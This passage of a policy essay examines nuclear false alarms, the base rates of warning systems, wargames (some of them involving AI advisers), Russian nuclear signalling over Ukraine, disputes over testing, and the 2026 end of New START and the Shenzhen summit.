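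Petrov judged the alarm false because he believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense. He also had reason to distrust the equipment. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system, which had entered service before it was fully ready. Ground radar showed no missiles, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) recounts. However, radar could not have detected real missiles in the first minutes, so the lack of a detection proved little at that stage.

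The political context could easily have led Petrov to the opposite conclusion, and an officer who relied on it might have confirmed the attack. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the KGB's main task since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike in 1983. Petrov was reassured by his belief about how a nuclear war would begin.

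According to Physics Today, the Russians would almost certainly have retaliated against an American attack. But a mistaken report from Petrov might not have led to a launch. The computer probably sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and officers at several higher levels would have assessed it. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. As far as outsiders can reconstruct the procedure, a satellite warning could have led at most to a preliminary command, and the missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Forden and colleagues are less sure what the launch arrangements were, but they report that the General Staff seems to have been phoning Petrov for information. His answer therefore probably mattered, though he was one safeguard among several.

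### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test entered the live system at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, and its screens showed an all-out Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the display was convincing because it had the features of a full attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles would therefore not have helped identify it as false. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

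Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* that officers had recognised the mistake from sensor data. Within a minute, he wrote, they noticed that the satellites were working normally and had seen no launches. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none. By Brown's account, the officers ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the headline of a later National Security Archive publication of documents, which states that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way. Brown's memo was partly meant to reassure, and it may have made the response look more orderly than it was.

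The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less like a real attack. At about 2:25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

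NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that its lines were open. They had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip was putting the digit 2 into them at random. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives three reasons why officers disbelieved the displays: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

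Yet the episode lasted 33 minutes. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents. NORAD reported no threat at 2:28 and judged the information false at 2:40. At 2:49 the duty officer in the Pentagon still raised the alert to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders, and two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater say the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the same kind of error appeared and bomber crews started their engines again.

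| Alarm | Cause | What exposed it | How far the response went |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | test data in the live system | satellites and radars showed no attack | fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| June 1980 | a faulty chip | no sensor data, illogical numbers, conflicting screens | bomber crews started engines and a command aircraft took off |
| September 1983 | probably sunlight on clouds | only five missiles, distrust of a new system, nothing on radar | the alarm probably reached the General Staff |

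Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the mechanical part. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) presents the political scientist Scott Sagan's less comforting view that the same alarms might have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Soviet officers might also have detected the American alert and responded with one of their own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official could not rule it out.

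The count of near misses is probably too low. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false warnings caused by its own computers, though its spokesmen thought they occurred two or three times a year. The public learned only decades later about a related failure on 28 May 1980, when for a brief time screens at one command post showed 2,020 missiles and screens at another showed 9,000.

### Which safeguards would survive automation

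A second sensor is the easiest safeguard to keep, since software can compare infrared and radar data faster than any officer, but its value depends largely on how the software presents the result. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command had some direct sensor data on one display and NORAD's analysis on another, and they could tell from the mismatch that something had broken. A program that merges everything into a single assessment would hide such a mismatch. Podvig imagines the same incident with a screen produced by sophisticated AI instead of one showing random numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if the people there did not know how the software had reached its conclusion.

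Judging context is harder to automate. A programmer could easily write Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but someone would have to think of it in advance. The rule may also be less safe today, because precise, low-yield weapons make a small first strike easier to imagine.

Petrov doubted his equipment because he knew how it had been built, which the satellite data did not show. Engineers can design a program to flag signals unlike any it has seen before, but in 1983 the reflections looked like missile exhaust. This resemblance weakens Austin Long's suggestion that AI could assess warnings by comparing new signals with records of past launches. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1980 American satellites already matched infrared signatures against those of earlier Soviet missiles, and that natural events often came close enough that people had to investigate.

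Software that finishes the analysis sooner could give officials longer to think, but it could also leave them less time if their government uses the gain to speed up its launch procedures. A few minutes can matter a great deal. In an account later given by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

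### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, or about one attack every 2,700 years, and the system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, the system would catch 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

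Cutting false alarms tenfold, from 10,000 to 1,000, would be a big technical improvement. But with the same 99 real alarms, about 91 percent of all alarms would still be false.

| Change from the starting case | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system catches every attack | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
| A hundred times fewer false alarms | 50% |
| Two independent sensors must both give an alarm | 99% |
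| The daily chance of attack rises to one in 1,000 | 91% |

A second sensor greatly reduces false alarms because the probabilities multiply. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. Requiring both to agree also means missing slightly more real attacks, about 2 percent instead of 1. But the calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. In November 1979 one source of false data fed screens at several command centres, so agreement among those screens was not independent evidence of an attack. If the same AI model interpreted both the infrared and the radar data, one flaw in the model could produce two false alarms that seemed to confirm each other.

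The last row of the table shows why a crisis is so dangerous. If an attack has become a thousand times more likely, an alarm that officers should almost certainly have dismissed a month earlier is probably real. Leaders who mistakenly believe an attack has become more likely, as some in Moscow did in 1983, will also conclude that a false alarm is probably real.

Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, so these figures are illustrative. By Hart and Goldwater's count, the United States held 147 conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980 to assess possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days, as well as four Threat Assessment Conferences, which were more serious. None concerned an actual attack. If the daily chance of an attack were one in a million, only about one in 7,300 of the more serious conferences would have concerned a real attack. Officers who disbelieved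 their screens were therefore very likely to be right, even before they checked the sensors. The habit of disbelief would be a weakness in a real attack, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have handled one that followed a burst of stray data.

### Wargames with officials

False alarms show how warning officers behave, but none reached the point where a president had to choose. Wargames can put people in that position. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford, told the Hoover Institution that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

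*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records of wargames that senior American officials played during the Cold War. Players explained their decisions in long discussions afterwards, which the government was more willing to release because the crises were imaginary. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) summarises the results of 26 games held between 1958 and 1972. Players mentioned fear of retaliation as a reason not to use nuclear weapons in twelve games, a lack of military usefulness in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

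Ludvik takes this as evidence against a moral taboo, which seems right if the taboo must be a belief that officials themselves hold. But concern for reputation often depends on other people's moral disapproval. A player who fears condemnation is in much the same position as Dulles in 1953. Players may also have had moral objections that they put in strategic language, as the four physicists did in 1966. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a 2021 study of wargames at the RAND Corporation, suggests the same about the 1950s.

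Pauly's method has other weaknesses. Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In a game called DETEX, the designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, but the players could not see how using them would deter further attack. Pauly classed their explanation as ambiguous, though it seems to be an argument that the weapons would not be useful. Some scenarios are too vague to interpret. The supporting material describes one game only as a "Poland crisis", and if it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not fight, the players' restraint would not be surprising.

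A wargame's outcome also depends on who plays, so it can be evidence about the players as much as about nuclear weapons. Officials in Pauly's games were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. At RAND, mathematicians were quicker to launch than social scientists.

### An experiment with cyber weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) made the wargame more like an experiment. The researchers recruited 580 players in 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Thailand. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, though only 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour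 invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams were told that they had a cyber weapon likely to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some were told that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon against them. Others were told both, or neither. Many theories predict that the vulnerable side will strike before it loses control of its forces.

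| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9 percent did in the second, and all of them held the cyber weapon. Vulnerable teams tended to become more careful, and some players doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. The groups were small, with roughly 29 teams in each, so 21 percent is about six teams.

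Confidence in the cyber weapon seems to have been the larger danger. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92 percent of the teams with both the weapon and the vulnerability. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon planned a cyberattack anyway. Many teams saw a cyberattack as covert and unlikely to cause escalation, and combined it with air or special-forces attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Players trusted the weapon more than they feared the vulnerability, even though the instructions had described both in nearly identical, uncertain terms.

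Vulnerability also led some teams to give lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or to automate the launch, to make sure they could retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful cyber attack on the command system. To preserve deterrence, these players were willing to take people out of the decision.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the nuclear taboo remained strong in their wargame. One team called firing nuclear weapons a Rubicon it did not want to cross first, and another removed its own head of state for pushing to use them. But many players said they wanted to avoid catastrophic losses, so the game is clearer evidence of a norm of non-use than of a moral taboo. Most teams that had the means to attack nuclear command systems were willing to do so once the crisis was severe, which suggests that the norm does not cover such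 attacks. Governments could agree to leave those systems alone, but Schneider and colleagues point out that neither side could verify the other's compliance.

### Games with AI in the room

Wargames that test AI in a similar way are only beginning. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games from early 2023 in which experienced players faced a rival whose use of AI was uncertain. That setup tests how people react to an enemy's AI more than how they use their own. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human council with an AI one in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The AI recommended a long list of measures, including plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications, while the people concentrated on large decisions about the issues they saw as most pressing. The same institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November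 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI adversary in an Arctic crisis, but the aim was to see whether the AI could imitate a state convincingly.

A game at the Hoover Institution in autumn 2025 dealt more directly with human control. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese military official who advised President Xi Jinping during a confrontation near Taiwan. The navy wanted to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and fire on threats. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group insisted that a person give the final order to fire, even as the crisis worsened. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American servicemen.

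The game's results are encouraging about what people will choose when asked directly whether to give up control. But the players were not tested on whether they would notice bad advice, and the weapons were conventional. If nearly every approaching ship or aircraft is harmless, even a system that is right about 95 percent of the time will raise mostly false alarms.

In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for large, repeated wargames of a nuclear crisis in which only some players have AI advice. Such games could vary how confident the software sounds or how much time players have, or give the software a known fault to see how often players catch it. Without a comparison of this kind, nobody can tell whether AI advice makes experienced people more or less likely to use nuclear weapons.

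### Why players may not act as leaders would

Wargame players know that nobody will die, which could make them bolder, or more cautious if they are officials who want to look responsible in front of colleagues. Some players do become absorbed in the game. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, said during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed how realistic Schelling's wargames had been. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet ended in an all-out nuclear exchange, and according to Rautenbach it helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

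Design choices also limit what a game can show. In the 2023 cyber game, teams had no live opponent, and the second scenario was the same whatever they had done in the first. This let Schneider and her colleagues compare 115 teams fairly, but no team faced the consequences of its plan. The cyber weapon was also deliberately more powerful than a real one would probably be.

Players in that game could also outvote a colleague who wanted to launch, whereas an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent. Advisers can argue for caution, but they restrain a president only if the president listens. In the 1960s, for example, the SIGMA games repeatedly gave officials evidence that American intervention in Vietnam had no good outcome, according to the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* (2024), but the Kennedy and Johnson administrations went ahead anyway.

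## What nuclear-armed states have done since 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin warned other countries not to interfere. Since then the largest nuclear powers have argued over testing, and the United States and Russia have let their last treaty on long-range forces expire. Unlike players in a wargame, these governments had real losses to fear, but most of the records that would show their motives will stay closed for decades.

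### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, finds only one that other governments needed to treat as serious. He thinks people use the word "threat" too loosely, which spreads more fear than the statements justify and leads people to stop paying attention when nothing happens.

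Perkovich separates words from actions. Among words, an allusion is a reminder that a state has nuclear weapons and could do great harm with them, while an expressed threat links a demand to possible nuclear use in the near future. Among actions, a gesture is a move with nuclear forces that a government wants others to notice, while preparation means getting weapons ready to fire. A government that intended to fire would probably hide its preparations so that the enemy could not strike first. Perkovich then asks a set of questions about each statement or move, and more yes answers mean greater danger.

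| Questions about a statement | Questions about a military move |
|---|---|
| Did it come from a leader who can order a launch? | Was it secret? |
| Does it contain a clear demand? | Is it exceptionally hard to detect? |
| Are the state's losses bad enough to meet its own criteria for nuclear use? | Is it rare? |
| Would the leader have to act at once? | Does it involve nuclear weapons? |
| | Does it fit an attack better than an effort to protect forces? |

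Most Russian signals do badly on these questions. On 19 February 2022, days before the invasion, Putin attended a Russian strategic forces exercise that camera crews filmed from many angles for a European audience. Putin, who can order a nuclear launch, gave the warning at the start of the war himself, but Russia had suffered no losses and its forces were not preparing a nuclear strike. Perkovich classes this episode as an allusion accompanied by a gesture.

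The exception came that autumn, when Ukrainian troops were driving Russian forces back around Kharkiv and Kherson. On 21 September Putin said that Russia would defend its territory with every weapon it had, adding, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence agencies had also intercepted Russian military communications, and they told President Biden that the chance of nuclear use was as high as 50 percent if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea came into doubt. Outsiders can check this case least, because nobody has published the intelligence and Perkovich has heard only vague hints that it included activity around tactical weapons.

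A French deployment in March 2022 shows how much judgement it still takes to apply the method. President Macron sent two more missile submarines to sea, putting three of France's four out at once for the first time. The move was rare, unannounced and nuclear, yet Perkovich considers it a gesture, because France faced no attack, had made no threat and wanted Moscow to detect the submarines. An analyst in Moscow would have had to guess that France wanted them detected.

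Putin also announced in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The new doctrine complicates Perkovich's question about losses, because a state that rewrites its criteria for nuclear use can make the same battlefield setback look more dangerous.

### How others responded, and why Russia held back

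Some of the pressure on Moscow came from governments whose support it needed. In October 2022 India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. In early November Xi Jinping, meeting the German chancellor, called on other countries to oppose both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. On 16 November the G20, which includes Russia, China and India, declared at its Bali summit that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Biden's officials supported this effort by making no nuclear allusions of their own, not even the stock phrase that all options were on the table.

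Putin had by then begun to retreat in public. On 27 October he denied that Russia had ever raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons, and said it had only hinted in response to Western statements. Perkovich writes that Putin, President Lukashenko of Belarus and others several times cited the condemnation that would follow nuclear use as a reason Russia was not making nuclear threats. If justifications reveal norms, as Finnemore and Sikkink argue, these denials show that Moscow recognised one. They are weak evidence that the norm restrained Moscow, because a state loses nothing by denying a threat after it has frightened people.

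World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* describes a panel of scholars who agreed that threats are a poor indicator of the taboo's strength. Lauren Sukin of the London School of Economics pointed out that the taboo concerns use, so a threat does not break it. Rebecca Gibbons added that deterrence has always depended on threats. The Bali declaration goes beyond the taboo because it condemns threats as well as use, which is hard to reconcile with the policies of several G20 members that rely on nuclear deterrence.

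Russia may have refrained from using nuclear weapons because it feared losing the support of China and India, or a conventional attack by NATO. Or it may simply have found other ways to stop the Ukrainians. In the same September speech, Putin announced a mobilisation of reservists, and in November his army withdrew from the city of Kherson to a more defensible line across the Dnipro river. Russian lines held after that and Crimea stayed in Russian hands, so the conditions in the American estimate were never met.

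The episode is evidence against the idea that a nuclear power will use its weapons to avoid any humiliating defeat, since Russia lost a regional capital it had just claimed to annex. But it cannot show whether Russia held back because of a strong norm, effective deterrence or a lack of military need. A harder test would be whether Russia still held back if a Ukrainian army were about to retake Crimea.

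### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck targets deep inside Pakistan. After the ceasefire, President Trump said the United States had prevented what could have been "a bad nuclear war". Perkovich cites two studies that conclude neither government made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. The Pakistani analysts Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb wrote one, and the Indian former diplomat Rakesh Sood wrote the other. According to Perkovich, the top leaders of both countries also avoided credible nuclear threats in the 1999 Kargil war and in the crises of 2002, 2008, 2016 and 2019.

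Yusuf was once Pakistan's national security adviser, and both he and Sood might want their countries to look responsible. Their agreement is still persuasive, because each had an obvious incentive to accuse the other side. If they are right, leaders in South Asia show restraint in what they say about nuclear weapons as well as in what they do with them.

It did not prevent the conventional war. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, in which two states that trust each other not to start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a smaller one. Each such war still carries some risk of escalation. Trump's remark shows how differently an outside government can interpret the same crisis.

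### The dispute over nuclear testing

In November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Moscow said it wanted parity with the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 and never ratified it, and that it would not test unless Washington did. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, describes the decision alongside earlier signs of strain. In 2020 American officials reportedly debated a test as a way to gain leverage over Russia and China, and after 2022 some Russian experts wanted one as a warning to the West. By 2023 satellite images showed new tunnels, roads or buildings at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites.

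The argument over nuclear testing became much sharper on 29 October 2025, when Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these tested delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosion. Trump's energy secretary said within days that the American tests would not involve one either. Putin nevertheless told his officials to develop options for resuming tests, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States went first. China said it was keeping to its moratorium.

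On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the shock by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling, and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that Washington had never before directly accused Beijing of violating its obligations under the test ban. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests. The test-ban organisation in Vienna recorded two tiny seismic events that day but could not determine their cause, and the Norwegian institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

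China would gain more from testing than its rivals would. It has carried out 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies which found that explosions between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a country improve its warhead designs. This makes the accusation plausible but doesn't prove it. It also means that the United States would lose more than it gained from a return to open testing. Every year since 1996, the US secretaries of energy and defence have certified that the arsenal does not need explosive tests, and Rusten argues that the United States and Russia would lose most if countries with less experience began to catch up.

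| Country | Last known test | Test-ban treaty | UN vote supporting the treaty, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | signed, not ratified | no |
| Russia | 1990 | withdrew ratification in 2023 | yes |
| China | 1996 | signed, not ratified | yes |
| France | 1996 | ratified | yes |
| United Kingdom | 1991 | ratified | yes |
| India | 1998 | not signed | abstained |
| Pakistan | 1998 | not signed | yes |
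| Israel | none confirmed | signed, not ratified | yes |
| North Korea | 2017 | not signed | did not vote |

The United States voted against the annual resolution on the treaty for the first time, saying it was not pursuing ratification and was reviewing its policy. It cast the only opposing vote, with 168 countries in favor and three abstaining. Support elsewhere is still growing. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant marking the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports that a 179th country had recently ratified it.

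The dispute continued through the autumn of 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned at a UN meeting on 31 August that any new test could set off others and start an arms race. On 24 September, Russia's foreign ministry called American statements about beginning test preparations especially alarming and a threat to the moratorium, according to *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (RIA Novosti, 2026). On 30 September, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would help it detect decoupled explosions like the one it accuses China of conducting. No country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since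 North Korea in 2017.

Governments have therefore not openly broken the norm against testing, but their commitment to it is weaker. The three largest powers still treat testing as wrong, since each denies wrongdoing and accuses another. DiNanno argued that China had hidden its test because it knew the test broke its commitments. But Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" makes American restraint depend on what others do, and Russia's promise depends on American restraint. If neither side can settle whether a very small test took place, an unproven accusation could be enough to release every state from its commitment.

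### From the ABM Treaty to New START

Treaties on long-range weapons began to decline much earlier. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, on the reasoning that neither side would accept limits on its own missiles if the other could defend against them. The United States left it in 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia has objected to American missile defences ever since. In 2019 the United States also left the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

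That left New START, which entered into force in February 2011. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The limit of 800 kept either country from building a reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly arm. In 2021 Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

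In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists his conditions for returning: the United States would have to stop supporting Ukraine, and future talks would have to include the French and British arsenals. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States stopped sending its own in response. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic. American officials still judged that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, although they thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

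In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi just before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes the understanding as a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic while talks continued.

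### Whether either side has gone above the limits

There is no public evidence that Russia or the United States has exceeded the old limits since they expired. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe them for as long as the United States did. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, though it had confirmed that it was ready to draw on its reserves and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use. Gatilov's remarks, reported in *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), are useful because he was criticising the United States and had every reason to mention a breach. Neither government now gives the other the data that would show whether it is still within the limits.

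Either side could quickly expand its deployed arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' estimates suggest that both could nearly double if each country loaded every missile and bomber as fully as possible.

| Force | Possible American increase | Possible Russian increase | How fast the United States could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 warheads | about 400 | slowly, with some silos taking years |
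| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | many months |
| Bombers | up to 800 weapons | hundreds | days or weeks |

The submarine figure is lower than the theoretical maximum of 800 to 900 because planners want some missiles to carry few warheads, so that a president can order a smaller strike. Putting nuclear weapons back on bombers is the fastest option, but it exposes the weapons to accidents and theft. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with New START. The work was to begin no earlier than March 2026. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load more warheads.

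### The American, Russian and Chinese reasons

The United States objects to what New START left out. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty's expiry marked the end of one era of arms control and, he hoped, the beginning of another. He called Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons. Citizen Digital's *US says new nuclear deal should include China* reports that he also accused China of exploiting American and Russian restraint and said its arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls".

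RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026) summarises three principles set out by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state: arms control must include more than two countries, must not overlook violations and must proceed from a position of strength. Rubio noted that China's arsenal had grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Some of Trump's opponents share part of this view. Thomas Wright, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, called the treaty with Russia after 2023 a "zombie extension" and argued that the United States should not have kept to its limits without demanding the return of inspections.

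These are serious reasons to want a different treaty, but weaker reasons to refuse a one-year freeze while the two sides negotiated one, since the United States had already lived with the same limits and lack of inspections for three years. Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association, warned that insisting on three-way talks could become an excuse for doing nothing with Moscow. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) also criticised the decision to give up limits on Russia in order to address China. Washington would reply that a freeze without verification rewards Russia for suspending the treaty and constrains the United States just as a second large rival appears.

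Russia's main argument is that nuclear weapons cannot be discussed separately from other issues. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, complained in 2023 that Washington wanted to discuss the issues that interested it and ignore Russia's. Just before the treaty expired, he said the United States would have to make far-reaching changes to its overall policy toward Russia before talks could begin. Moscow also blames the United States for leaving Putin's offer unanswered. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization were still expressing regret that Washington had not taken it up.

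Moscow's statements are not very consistent. In September 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called for long expert negotiations and said they should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In early August, a source had told the Russian daily Kommersant that Russia and the United States had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia could fairly answer that it had made an offer and was waiting for a reply. But it had also tied arms control to the war in Ukraine, which made any agreement much harder to reach.

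China says that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals must cut first. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, said in February that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and he urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer. Beijing also links nuclear talks to wider relations, and in 2024 it suspended talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. China's 620 warheads are about a sixth of the American stockpile, which supports its argument today. A country with a smaller force also risks more by revealing where its weapons are. However, Beijing has not said at what size it would join, and its arsenal has roughly tripled in six years.

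Washington has also tried a more modest approach. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. The visits would not limit weapons, but they could restore some of the information that treaties used to provide.

### The NPT conference and the Shenzhen declaration

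NPT members meet roughly every five years to review how well they are keeping the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, as Perry World House notes. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed. This time, members could not jointly restate even the bargain on which the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons depends. That does not mean that the norm has collapsed, because the treaty remains in force and its members' obligations have not changed. They met after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, and two months after France announced an increase in its arsenal.

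Six months later, on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Trump, Xi and Putin, met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen for the first summit of its kind. In a joint declaration they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Trump's stated aim had been denuclearisation.

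The declaration has some value. A norm has to be collective, and the leaders of three hostile governments endorsed the same sentence when they could agree on very little else. China refuses three-way negotiations on reductions but accepted a three-way dialogue on risk, and its foreign minister promised further coordination among officials. Trump said that he and Xi had also agreed that having guardrails for AI was good.

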